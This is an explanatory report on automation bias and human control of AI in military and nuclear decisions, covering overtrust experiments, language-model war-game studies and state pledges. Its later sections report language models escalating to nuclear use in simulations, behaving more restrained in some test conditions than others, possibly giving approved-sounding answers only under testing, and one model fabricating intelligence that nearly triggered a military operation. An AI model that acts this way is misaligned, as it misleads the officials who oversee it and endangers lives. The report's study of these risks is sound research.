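Investigators of a real strike can seldom establish what an officer would have decided without the software, but experimenters can compare people who receive a machine's advice with people who do not. They can also choose when the advice is wrong and count how often people correctly overrule it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have begun to test the machine advisers as well, by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, into simulated crises.

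### Missed events and wrong prompts

In a well-known early experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that the students without the computer did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the computer had a much lower response rate than those who relied on the instruments alone.

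The students with the computer showed both forms of automation bias. They made *omission errors*, failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and *commission errors*, following a wrong prompt although other evidence contradicted it.

The students in the simple simulator had little training and risked nothing by making mistakes. They could also do the task well from the instruments alone, so the computer added little. A radar operator watching hundreds of tracks needs the help much more and would probably do worse without it. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because professional pilots used to computerised cockpits also made such errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them.

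### People who cannot check the advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong. Participants didn't know that its answers were random, and nobody told them whether their own answers were right.

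| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' first answers were right about two-thirds of the time, so the robot, whose advice was random, was usually wrong when it contradicted them. After a disagreement, they were right less than half the time. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander who took that extra confidence as a sign that a target was valid would be relying on a random guess.

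Participants may have had good reason to change their answers. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, they had no way to check them, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If someone is 55% sure of an answer and believes that the robot is right 70% of the time, a disagreement lowers the chance that the first answer was right to about 34%, so changing it is sensible. Twelve rounds were also too few for participants to tell that the robot's advice was random. A participant who was right 70% of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and the random robot disagreed in six.

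The participants' mistake was therefore to assume that the robot was competent. Similarly, an officer who sees a target's score but none of the intelligence behind it can only guess how far to trust the score.

Holbrook and colleagues emphasise that their task doesn't resemble real military identification and wasn't particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating it with military personnel. Participants still took it seriously enough to be more reluctant to abandon a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one. The robot's human-like appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box, so ordinary software on a screen could have a similar effect.

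### People who can check it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied a task in which people could usually check the advice. Their sample was 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and cities in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

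Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the evidence about real experts is limited, although the researchers also measured familiarity and practical experience.

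In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task for *What is Human in Judgment?*. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which anyone could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers switched to its wrong answer, compared with 18.2% of civilians', after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. (The unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0% look much lower because they are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.)

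This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military education caused the difference. The Army selects its cadets, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

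The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. In this experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, although it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more. Doing so would protect the cadets in a real operation only if the tests had covered the conditions they were facing. Patriot's operators were also trained to trust their software, which did not suit the war they were fighting.

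### Rejecting good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers counted advice as followed only if someone switched answers, so the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer.

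A person who changes their mind too often when a robot's advice is random may, at the same rate, change it too rarely when the advice is accurate. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time without help, like the laboratory participants in the drone experiment, and changes 58% of their answers when a robot disagrees. If the robot were right 95% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to the person's, the person's accuracy would rise to about 85%. Always following the robot would raise it to 95%.

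*What is Human in Judgment?* cites the crew of USS Vincennes as an example of people rejecting correct information from their computer. But the captain's adviser never checked the readout, so the case seems to show a failure to consult the machine more than distrust of it.

People may also be more sceptical when the advice concerns morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. But these are self-reports, and people may not notice when advice has influenced them. The pilots Mosier and colleagues tested tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared.

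### Training, second opinions and accountability

Training can reduce commission errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong prompts, but they missed just as many events when the machine gave no alert. A wrong prompt gives the operator something to question, but to catch an event without an alert, the operator has to keep checking systems that appear to be working normally.

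Crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The two-person rule therefore offers limited protection against a false warning, especially if both people rely on the same screen.

When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. An armed force therefore shouldn't assume that requiring an officer to sign for a strike will make them examine the target more carefully.

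Another remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show the answer only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants answered before hearing from the robot in every round, and still changed most of their answers when it disagreed. Deciding first probably helps most when people can check the evidence again. The cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide again, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory. Deciding first is also impossible when the software has filtered out a missile, because the operator never sees it.

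*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Maven's automatically drafted legal justifications would be worth testing for this effect, because a fluent argument could make a target seem better checked than it is.

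The same paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A highly accurate system may still be safer overall, because it gives people fewer wrong recommendations to follow. But engineers who make a warning system ten times more reliable shouldn't expect the operator to catch the same share of its errors as before.

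Software may continue to influence a person's judgment for some time after it is switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after they lost access to it, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. An officer who learned to recognise targets from faulty software might therefore be a poor check on the next version.

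Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. An operator may fail because the display hides the evidence or because there are too many alarms to examine, although the term "over-reliance" suggests that the operator is lazy or credulous.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In all of these experiments on people, somebody designed the machine's advice, whether right or wrong. To find out what language models choose by themselves, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

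Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The program then revealed both choices. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model had reached the nuclear options, each turn carried a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would replace its choice with a more extreme one.

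Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). He gave each option a number and counted everything from 450 upwards as use, starting with a single tactical strike on a military target. But two of the higher options, targeting major cities while demanding surrender and preparing a full strike as a last warning, are only threats. Some of the counted actions may also have been accidents. The 95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

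All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It reached the 450 level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Against other models, it won no games without a deadline and six of eight with one. A safety test that used only scenarios without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look restrained. The scenarios with deadlines also had more threatening descriptions, so the deadline may not be the only cause, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two.

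The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. One scenario included the statement "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and described decisive nuclear action as necessary for success. Another required the models to consider all options, despite the nuclear taboo (the strong norm against using nuclear weapons). Never making concessions in such a game may simply be a model's strategy for winning.

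But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini escalated much further in the same scenario. The choice of model clearly mattered, but 21 games are too few to measure the differences precisely.

### Language models giving a single recommendation

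For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of a few courses of action. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. GLM, a Chinese model, had the highest rate, but threats accounted for 22 of its 23 percentage points. Gemini recommended a strike most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

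These numbers look far lower than the 95% from Payne's games, partly because they are percentages of single answers rather than whole games. Games in his tournament averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games of that length. The difference in counting could explain much of the gap, and the rules and the broad definition of use might explain the rest. Jensen and colleagues did not repeat the games, so their results neither confirm nor refute Payne's.

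The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on about a third of the questions at least two runs differed from the most common answer. Some of this variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time. They also let the models answer with some randomness, which a developer could reduce. But a staff officer who asked once would see a single confident answer and might not know that the model could recommend something else if asked again.

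Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a realistic view of a weak state with few other means of defence, or a stereotype. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the scenario added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Real briefings in a nuclear crisis would probably include both details.

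Earlier studies with older models found similar problems. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues reported that models escalated suddenly and in hard-to-predict ways in war games between invented countries. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

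### Why a game may not predict advice

People also behave differently in games than in real life. Some teams in the war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer launched nuclear weapons, whereas no leader has used one since 1945. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people under the same rules would have been more restrained.

A model that plays a leader in a game tries to win, but one that advises a leader has to answer the question it is given. If an officer asks for three options and the risks of each, the model might describe a nuclear strike without recommending it. A model deployed as an adviser would also have different instructions, classified reports and perhaps extra training. People could question its assumptions or ask for an option it had left out. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he sees the games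 as a way to understand how the models reason.

The games could also make models look safer than they are. A model might recommend restraint in a test because it has learned that people rate such answers highly, then change its advice when the user insists that defeat is certain. Newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested and may be more or less inclined to escalate. His results and those of Jensen's team are poor estimates of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real president, but they are useful warnings about what to test, especially the effects of deadlines and of asking the same question twice.

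### What carries over to trained officers

| Finding | Does it apply to trained officers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss events that the machine doesn't flag | Probably | Professional pilots are vulnerable to it, and training and a second crew member did not reduce it |
| People defer when they can't check the advice | Probably | Training gives an officer no extra evidence about a particular target |
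| People reverse about 60% of their answers when a robot disagrees | Not as a number | The rate depends on the task and on how good they think the robot is |
| Cadets follow wrong advice less often than civilians | Perhaps | Cadets become officers, but their mistakes in the test cost nothing |
| Models escalate more as a deadline approaches | Unclear | It was strongest in one model, in scenarios that also raised the stakes |

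Wrong advice from a machine can mislead experts too. Experienced radiologists, for example, read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong recommendation. An expert can spot an absurd suggestion, but may have to check a plausible one as much as a beginner would.

The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, about as long as a ship's crew might have for each of several missiles. But the cadets had nothing else to do, while the captain of the Vincennes was also fighting gunboats. Stress might make officers trust the machine more. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that people in demanding situations are more likely to treat a machine as human-like, partly because they want to connect with their teammates. But stress could also make officers stick to a first impression and ignore the machine, as the Vincennes crew apparently did.

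None of these experiments reproduces the position of a president facing a nuclear alarm. A president has a few minutes to decide instead of a few seconds, but has little practice and relies on advisers who may have used the software themselves. A cadet who rejects a wrong label in a test can see the aircraft's tail, but a president usually can't see comparable evidence directly and would depend on somebody in the conference to mention that the radar had detected nothing.

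### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would put serving officers in their normal crews, with realistic displays, other work to do and a mixture of real attacks and false alarms. Researchers would randomly assign crews to have no software, the software alone, or the software and direct access to an independent sensor. They would need to count lost ships as well as destroyed airliners. The software would also need to miss some attacks altogether, which the aircraft-identification experiments did not test.

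The main obstacle to these experiments is that good software is rarely wrong. Suppose a navy wants to know whether a new procedure halves the rate at which officers follow wrong advice, from 10% to 5%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 430 wrong recommendations with the procedure and 430 without it. If the software errs once in 1,000 recommendations and each officer sees 100 a day, each group would need 4,300 officer-days. Researchers could make the software fail more often, but officers would then trust it less than they trust the real system. A more practical design would give each of 860 officers a long run of good advice followed by one plausible mistake.

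Armed forces could shorten the work by planting false cases in routine operations. This might be safe for a list of targets if someone could be certain of removing the false cases before a strike. It would be reckless in a nuclear warning centre. In 1979, a simulated attack got into the live display at one such centre.

To test language models as advisers, researchers could run crisis exercises in which some officers get a model's advice, some get a human staff's and some get neither. They could then add a deadline to the model's instructions, or ask it the same question again, and see whether its advice changed and whether the officers noticed. The exercises would need new scenarios, because a model trained on accounts of Stanislav Petrov may identify a Soviet satellite's detection of five missiles as a false alarm without being any better at recognising false alarms it hasn't seen before.

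## Nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported keeping people in control of nuclear weapons as they adopt AI, but their wording differs in important ways. A promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons covers only the authorisation step, while one that also mentions informing that decision extends to the warnings and options a leader receives, where automation bias could do the most damage.

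### What each state has promised

The table quotes the pledges from the Arms Control Association's collection as of July 2026. Two come from national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The text of Russia's pledge is an unofficial machine translation.

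| Pledge | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing, deciding and executing |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Keeps a human "in the loop"; this applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions | Informing, deciding and executing |
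| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Unauthorised use |
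| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Deciding |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Deciding |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing, deciding and executing |
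| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Britain separately promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. France repeated the joint 2022 commitment in its report to the NPT conference.

In its submission, Pakistan supports a principle and urges other nuclear states to adopt it, which is a little weaker than a promise about its own weapons. But Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint uses the wider wording about informing and executing. The United States, Britain and France endorsed it too, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted that wording.

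The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*, so it could hardly promise how it would control them. That reason doesn't apply to North Korea, which adopted a law in 2022 on when it would use its nuclear weapons, including pre-emptively.

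### Informing, deciding and executing

The Biden–Xi statement and India's pledge concern only the leader's decision. They do not cover the filtering, classification and recommendation that inform that decision, or its execution by commanders and crews.

Section 1638 covers the steps after the president gives an order. "Positive human actions" presumably include a crew turning its keys, so a system that launched missiles automatically on receiving the order would conflict with the policy. Section 1638 is the only text in the table that Congress has passed into law, though it states what AI "should not" do and sets no penalty. It does not address a false warning that leads the president to give a genuine order.

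The Chinese sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons specifically. Its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, which would not include a launch that China's leaders ordered because of a false warning. Russia's wording could cover every step or very little, depending on what counts as a "decisive" human role.

The 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France is the most ambitious, but its scope depends on what "critical" means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that no government had fully spelled out which actions are critical to informing a nuclear decision. Filtering seems critical, because if software discards the signal of a real missile, no human sees it. Yet warning systems have to discard most signals automatically, because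 there are too many for staff to review. The three governments must therefore have meant to exempt some automation, but they haven't published which.

The American phrase "in the loop" causes a similar problem, because the Pentagon defined it for attacks on specific targets. Nobody authorises an attack when assessing a radar track, so its meaning at that stage isn't obvious. It could mean that an officer must approve every assessment before it goes further, or only that an officer sees it.

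The 2026 American report also dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" and added "in all cases". The new version may be stricter, since it no longer exempts actions that aren't critical, or it may equally be looser, since one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the older policy, which is probably what the drafters intended.

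### A misclassified launch and a list of options

Suppose software mislabels a space rocket as a nuclear missile. An officer glances at the label and passes it on, and the president orders retaliation. In another crisis, the warning is correct, but software draws up a list of possible strikes. A planner approves the list without knowing what the software left out, and the president chooses from it. The table compares these cases with a fully automated launch.

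| Pledge | A machine decides to launch | A person retaliates after software misclassifies a rocket | A person picks from options that software drew up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, India, Pakistan's submission | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 1638 | Against the policy | Allowed if people carry out the order | Allowed if people carry out the order |
| The 2022 joint paper, the 2022 US review and the 2026 US report | Forbidden | Allowed if the officer's glance is enough involvement | Allowed if the planner's approval is enough involvement |
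| China | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Russia | Probably forbidden | Depends on "decisive" | Depends on "decisive" |

A pledge can only forbid ways of working that make mistakes more likely. The wider wording would at least rule out a display that sent the president the software's label with no human assessment. But human involvement was only part of what stopped the false alarm of June 1980. The officers also had direct data from the sensors, and none of the pledges promises that people will have any independent evidence.

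Using software to draw up strike options is less dangerous when people have plenty of time to check them. American planners and lawyers prepare most strike options in advance, and they could spend weeks checking a software-written draft. They could not do that with a list produced ten minutes into an attack, but the pledges do not distinguish between the two cases.

The pledges also set no minimum time for a person to decide. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a reason to make India's strike sound reckless, and nobody has confirmed the figure. If it is roughly right, Pakistan could keep a human in control and still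 leave that person reliant on the first label given to the missile.

China may also be moving towards faster decisions. American officials say it might be adopting launch on warning, and a retired colonel from its missile force has claimed that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Human control would offer little reassurance if the decision came to depend on a few minutes of sensor data.

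The pledges also don't cover AI in conventional weapons, which can affect nuclear decisions even when it is outside the nuclear command system. According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. A country that loses a radar has less evidence to check the next alarm against. Governments could keep their pledges about nuclear command while such strikes made a false warning harder to detect.

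### The UN resolution of 2025

Mexico tried to turn the separate statements into a common demand through the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they will implement those policies.

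A committee of the Assembly approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No state with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore think tank RSIS.

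The United States, China, Britain and France all declined to support the text, even though its preamble refers approvingly to pledges they had already made. It quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the British and French promise about informing and executing decisions.

The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored how AI could improve nuclear command. They had a point, because the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. AI might also detect an attack sooner and give leaders more time. But requiring human control would not have prevented anyone from using AI for this, so the omission seems a weak reason to vote against the whole text. China gave a similar reason for abstaining.

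Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. This objection is less persuasive because, as of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce human control.

Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only the command system, not other dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and that it overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose. Both complaints are fair. Even the term "command, control and communications" means different things in different countries. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American definition also includes warning, planning and the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore both promise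 human control over these systems but mean different equipment.

RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers mainly wanted to avoid a new expectation about their behaviour, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The United States was also more broadly hostile to international rules on AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime". The United Nations reported that the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain and France did not vote against it, so their opposition to the nuclear text was evidently more specific.

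*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether that session has produced a successor resolution.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control in other forums. In late November 2026 a Mexican diplomat, Braulio Fausto, told a forum of anti-nuclear campaigners that AI could leave people less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. He also accepted that it might identify threats more accurately, according to Karim (2026) in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. On 4 December the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to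 ensure human control. Their warning about AI explicitly mentioned early-warning systems, unlike most of the nuclear powers' own pledges. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the members' conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Bills in the US Congress

A law is harder to undo than a policy statement because a president can't repeal it alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would be firmer than section 1638 and would clearly prevent the United States from building an AI system that could order retaliation by itself.

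The law's effect on earlier steps would depend on its final wording. A ban on AI *making* the decision wouldn't affect warning or planning, but a lawyer could argue that a ban on using AI *for* the decision also covers advice to the president. The committee probably didn't intend that reading, since it left out a wider restriction that was already available.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced that restriction in a separate bill on 2 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Depending on how the law defined targeting, this could stop software from drawing up strike options. Pranay Vaddi has suggested that AI could flag targets that an earlier strike had probably destroyed. This could prevent a pointless second nuclear strike, but the ban might make it illegal.

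A targeting ban would not cover the misclassified rocket, because classifying an incoming object is part of warning. This is a strange omission, since much nuclear targeting takes place in peacetime, when people can check the software's work, whereas a warning has to be checked in minutes. Gillibrand's bill still addresses a real problem, because a president in a short crisis mostly chooses from prepared options, but it would not be enough to protect the decision from bad software.

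Neither proposal was law by late November. The narrower ban could still pass, change or fail along with the rest of the draft defence act. There is no public sign that Gillibrand's bill has advanced since June, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Is a loose norm worth having?

The pledges clearly rule out little beyond a machine that decides to launch nuclear weapons. Few people want such a machine, and no government has announced plans for one. A pledge that covers only the decision to launch would probably allow even the Soviet Perimeter system, as long as an officer in the bunker gave the order.

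Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a government is keeping its pledge. Nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a state owns, and their software, like that of autonomous drones, could change after an inspection. Nor can outsiders depend on a state to reveal a dead hand that breaks its pledge. A state that builds one to deter attack has some reason to reveal it, but the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter.

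Verification matters less for promises about the final decision than for most arms control promises. Leaders generally want to keep the power to start or avoid a nuclear war, so they give up little by promising to keep it. If a rival secretly automated its retaliation, the world would become more dangerous, but a state that had kept its promise would gain nothing by copying it. The incentives are worse for early warning. A government that thinks a rival's AI can find its missiles, or detect an attack faster, has a reason to automate more of its own warning system. The promises about informing a decision therefore have the greatest need for definitions and some means of checking, but currently lack both.

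The greatest risk of the pledges is that they give false reassurance. An official who says that a human will always decide may be right about who gives the launch order, but may also leave the impression that AI has no influence on it. A pledge would be worse than none if it led legislators to stop asking about warning software.

That is a reason to describe the pledges accurately rather than to give them up. Rival states could all accept them partly because they are loosely worded. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements. Insisting on one definition now would probably lose Russia's support, and perhaps that of others, and the text still couldn't be verified.

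The norm has also proved somewhat durable. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, although it had inherited the pledge from Biden and was resisting international rules on AI at the time. It could have dropped the pledge as easily as it repeated it. An officer or engineer who is told to automate too much can now point to a stated national policy, and a member of Congress can try to write that policy into law.

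A public pledge may also make an automated threat slightly harder to use. In experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, the British public found a nuclear threat more credible when a computer controlled the launch. A leader who made such a threat after pledging to keep humans in control would openly break that commitment and could lose some support from countries that had stayed neutral, though this would be only a small deterrent to someone already willing to threaten nuclear war.

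The nuclear powers could improve on this without first agreeing on a definition. Each could publish its own list of the steps it considers critical to informing a nuclear decision, and say what a person must do at each one. Resolution 80/23 already urges them to publish such policies. A list need not reveal how a sensor works or where a command post is. Even a short one would let outsiders ask why a state had included, for example, classification but not filtering.

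## Proposals to extend human authorisation to AI-assisted decisions

In the spring of 2026, a US military aircraft took off with armed troops to board a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters. Intelligence indicated that the ship was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Minutes before the operation was due to start, officials looking for further corroboration discovered that a language model had fabricated the claim. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which apparently combined secret intercepts with material from the internet. CNN reported the near miss on 18 September, and an article in the Japanese business publication Toyo Keizai, *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, summarises it.

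*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) complains that the technology world is too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real one. The article credits the human in the loop, because a commander held the final decision. But the commander would presumably have relied on the same false intelligence. The officials caught the error because they looked for other evidence, and they nearly ran out of time. Proposals to extend human authorisation would make such checks compulsory when software informs an order to use force.

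### The main argument

The case for extension has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person's approval catches a machine's error only if that person has independent evidence, time to examine it and freedom to refuse.
2. Decision support software can take away all three before the person decides.
3. The person usually can't get them back at the moment of approval.
4. Therefore, if the purpose of requiring approval is to catch errors, the requirement must also cover the steps that inform the order.

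The person authorising force loses independent evidence when software merges the satellite and radar data into one label and passes on only the label. They lose time to check recommendations when the software produces them too quickly. Their freedom to refuse depends partly on their superiors, because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, subordinates tend to copy superiors who approve the software's advice with little scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that such deference can reduce a human in the loop to an observer without any change in the rules.

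The third premise is most convincing for nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks a missile's flight would probably be too short for anyone to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. By contrast, a commander with a list of buildings to bomb can often send it back and ask for a recent photograph.

The second premise is only that software *can* remove these conditions, so the conclusion doesn't apply to all software equally. A program that displays the radar echo beside its label, for example, leaves the evidence in place. Amoroso and colleagues want people to be able to assess whether the software has perceived the world correctly, to judge its recommendations and their likely effects, and to reject them. They adapted this standard from one the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. The argument doesn't require a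 person to approve every output.

Others have raised the same problem without settling on a standard. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what "in the loop" would mean if a president were "informed only by screens driven by GPT". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that none of the main international efforts deals adequately with decision support. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) reports that Ed Markey and Ted Lieu have introduced a bill in Congress to require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch.

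### Responsibility and selection

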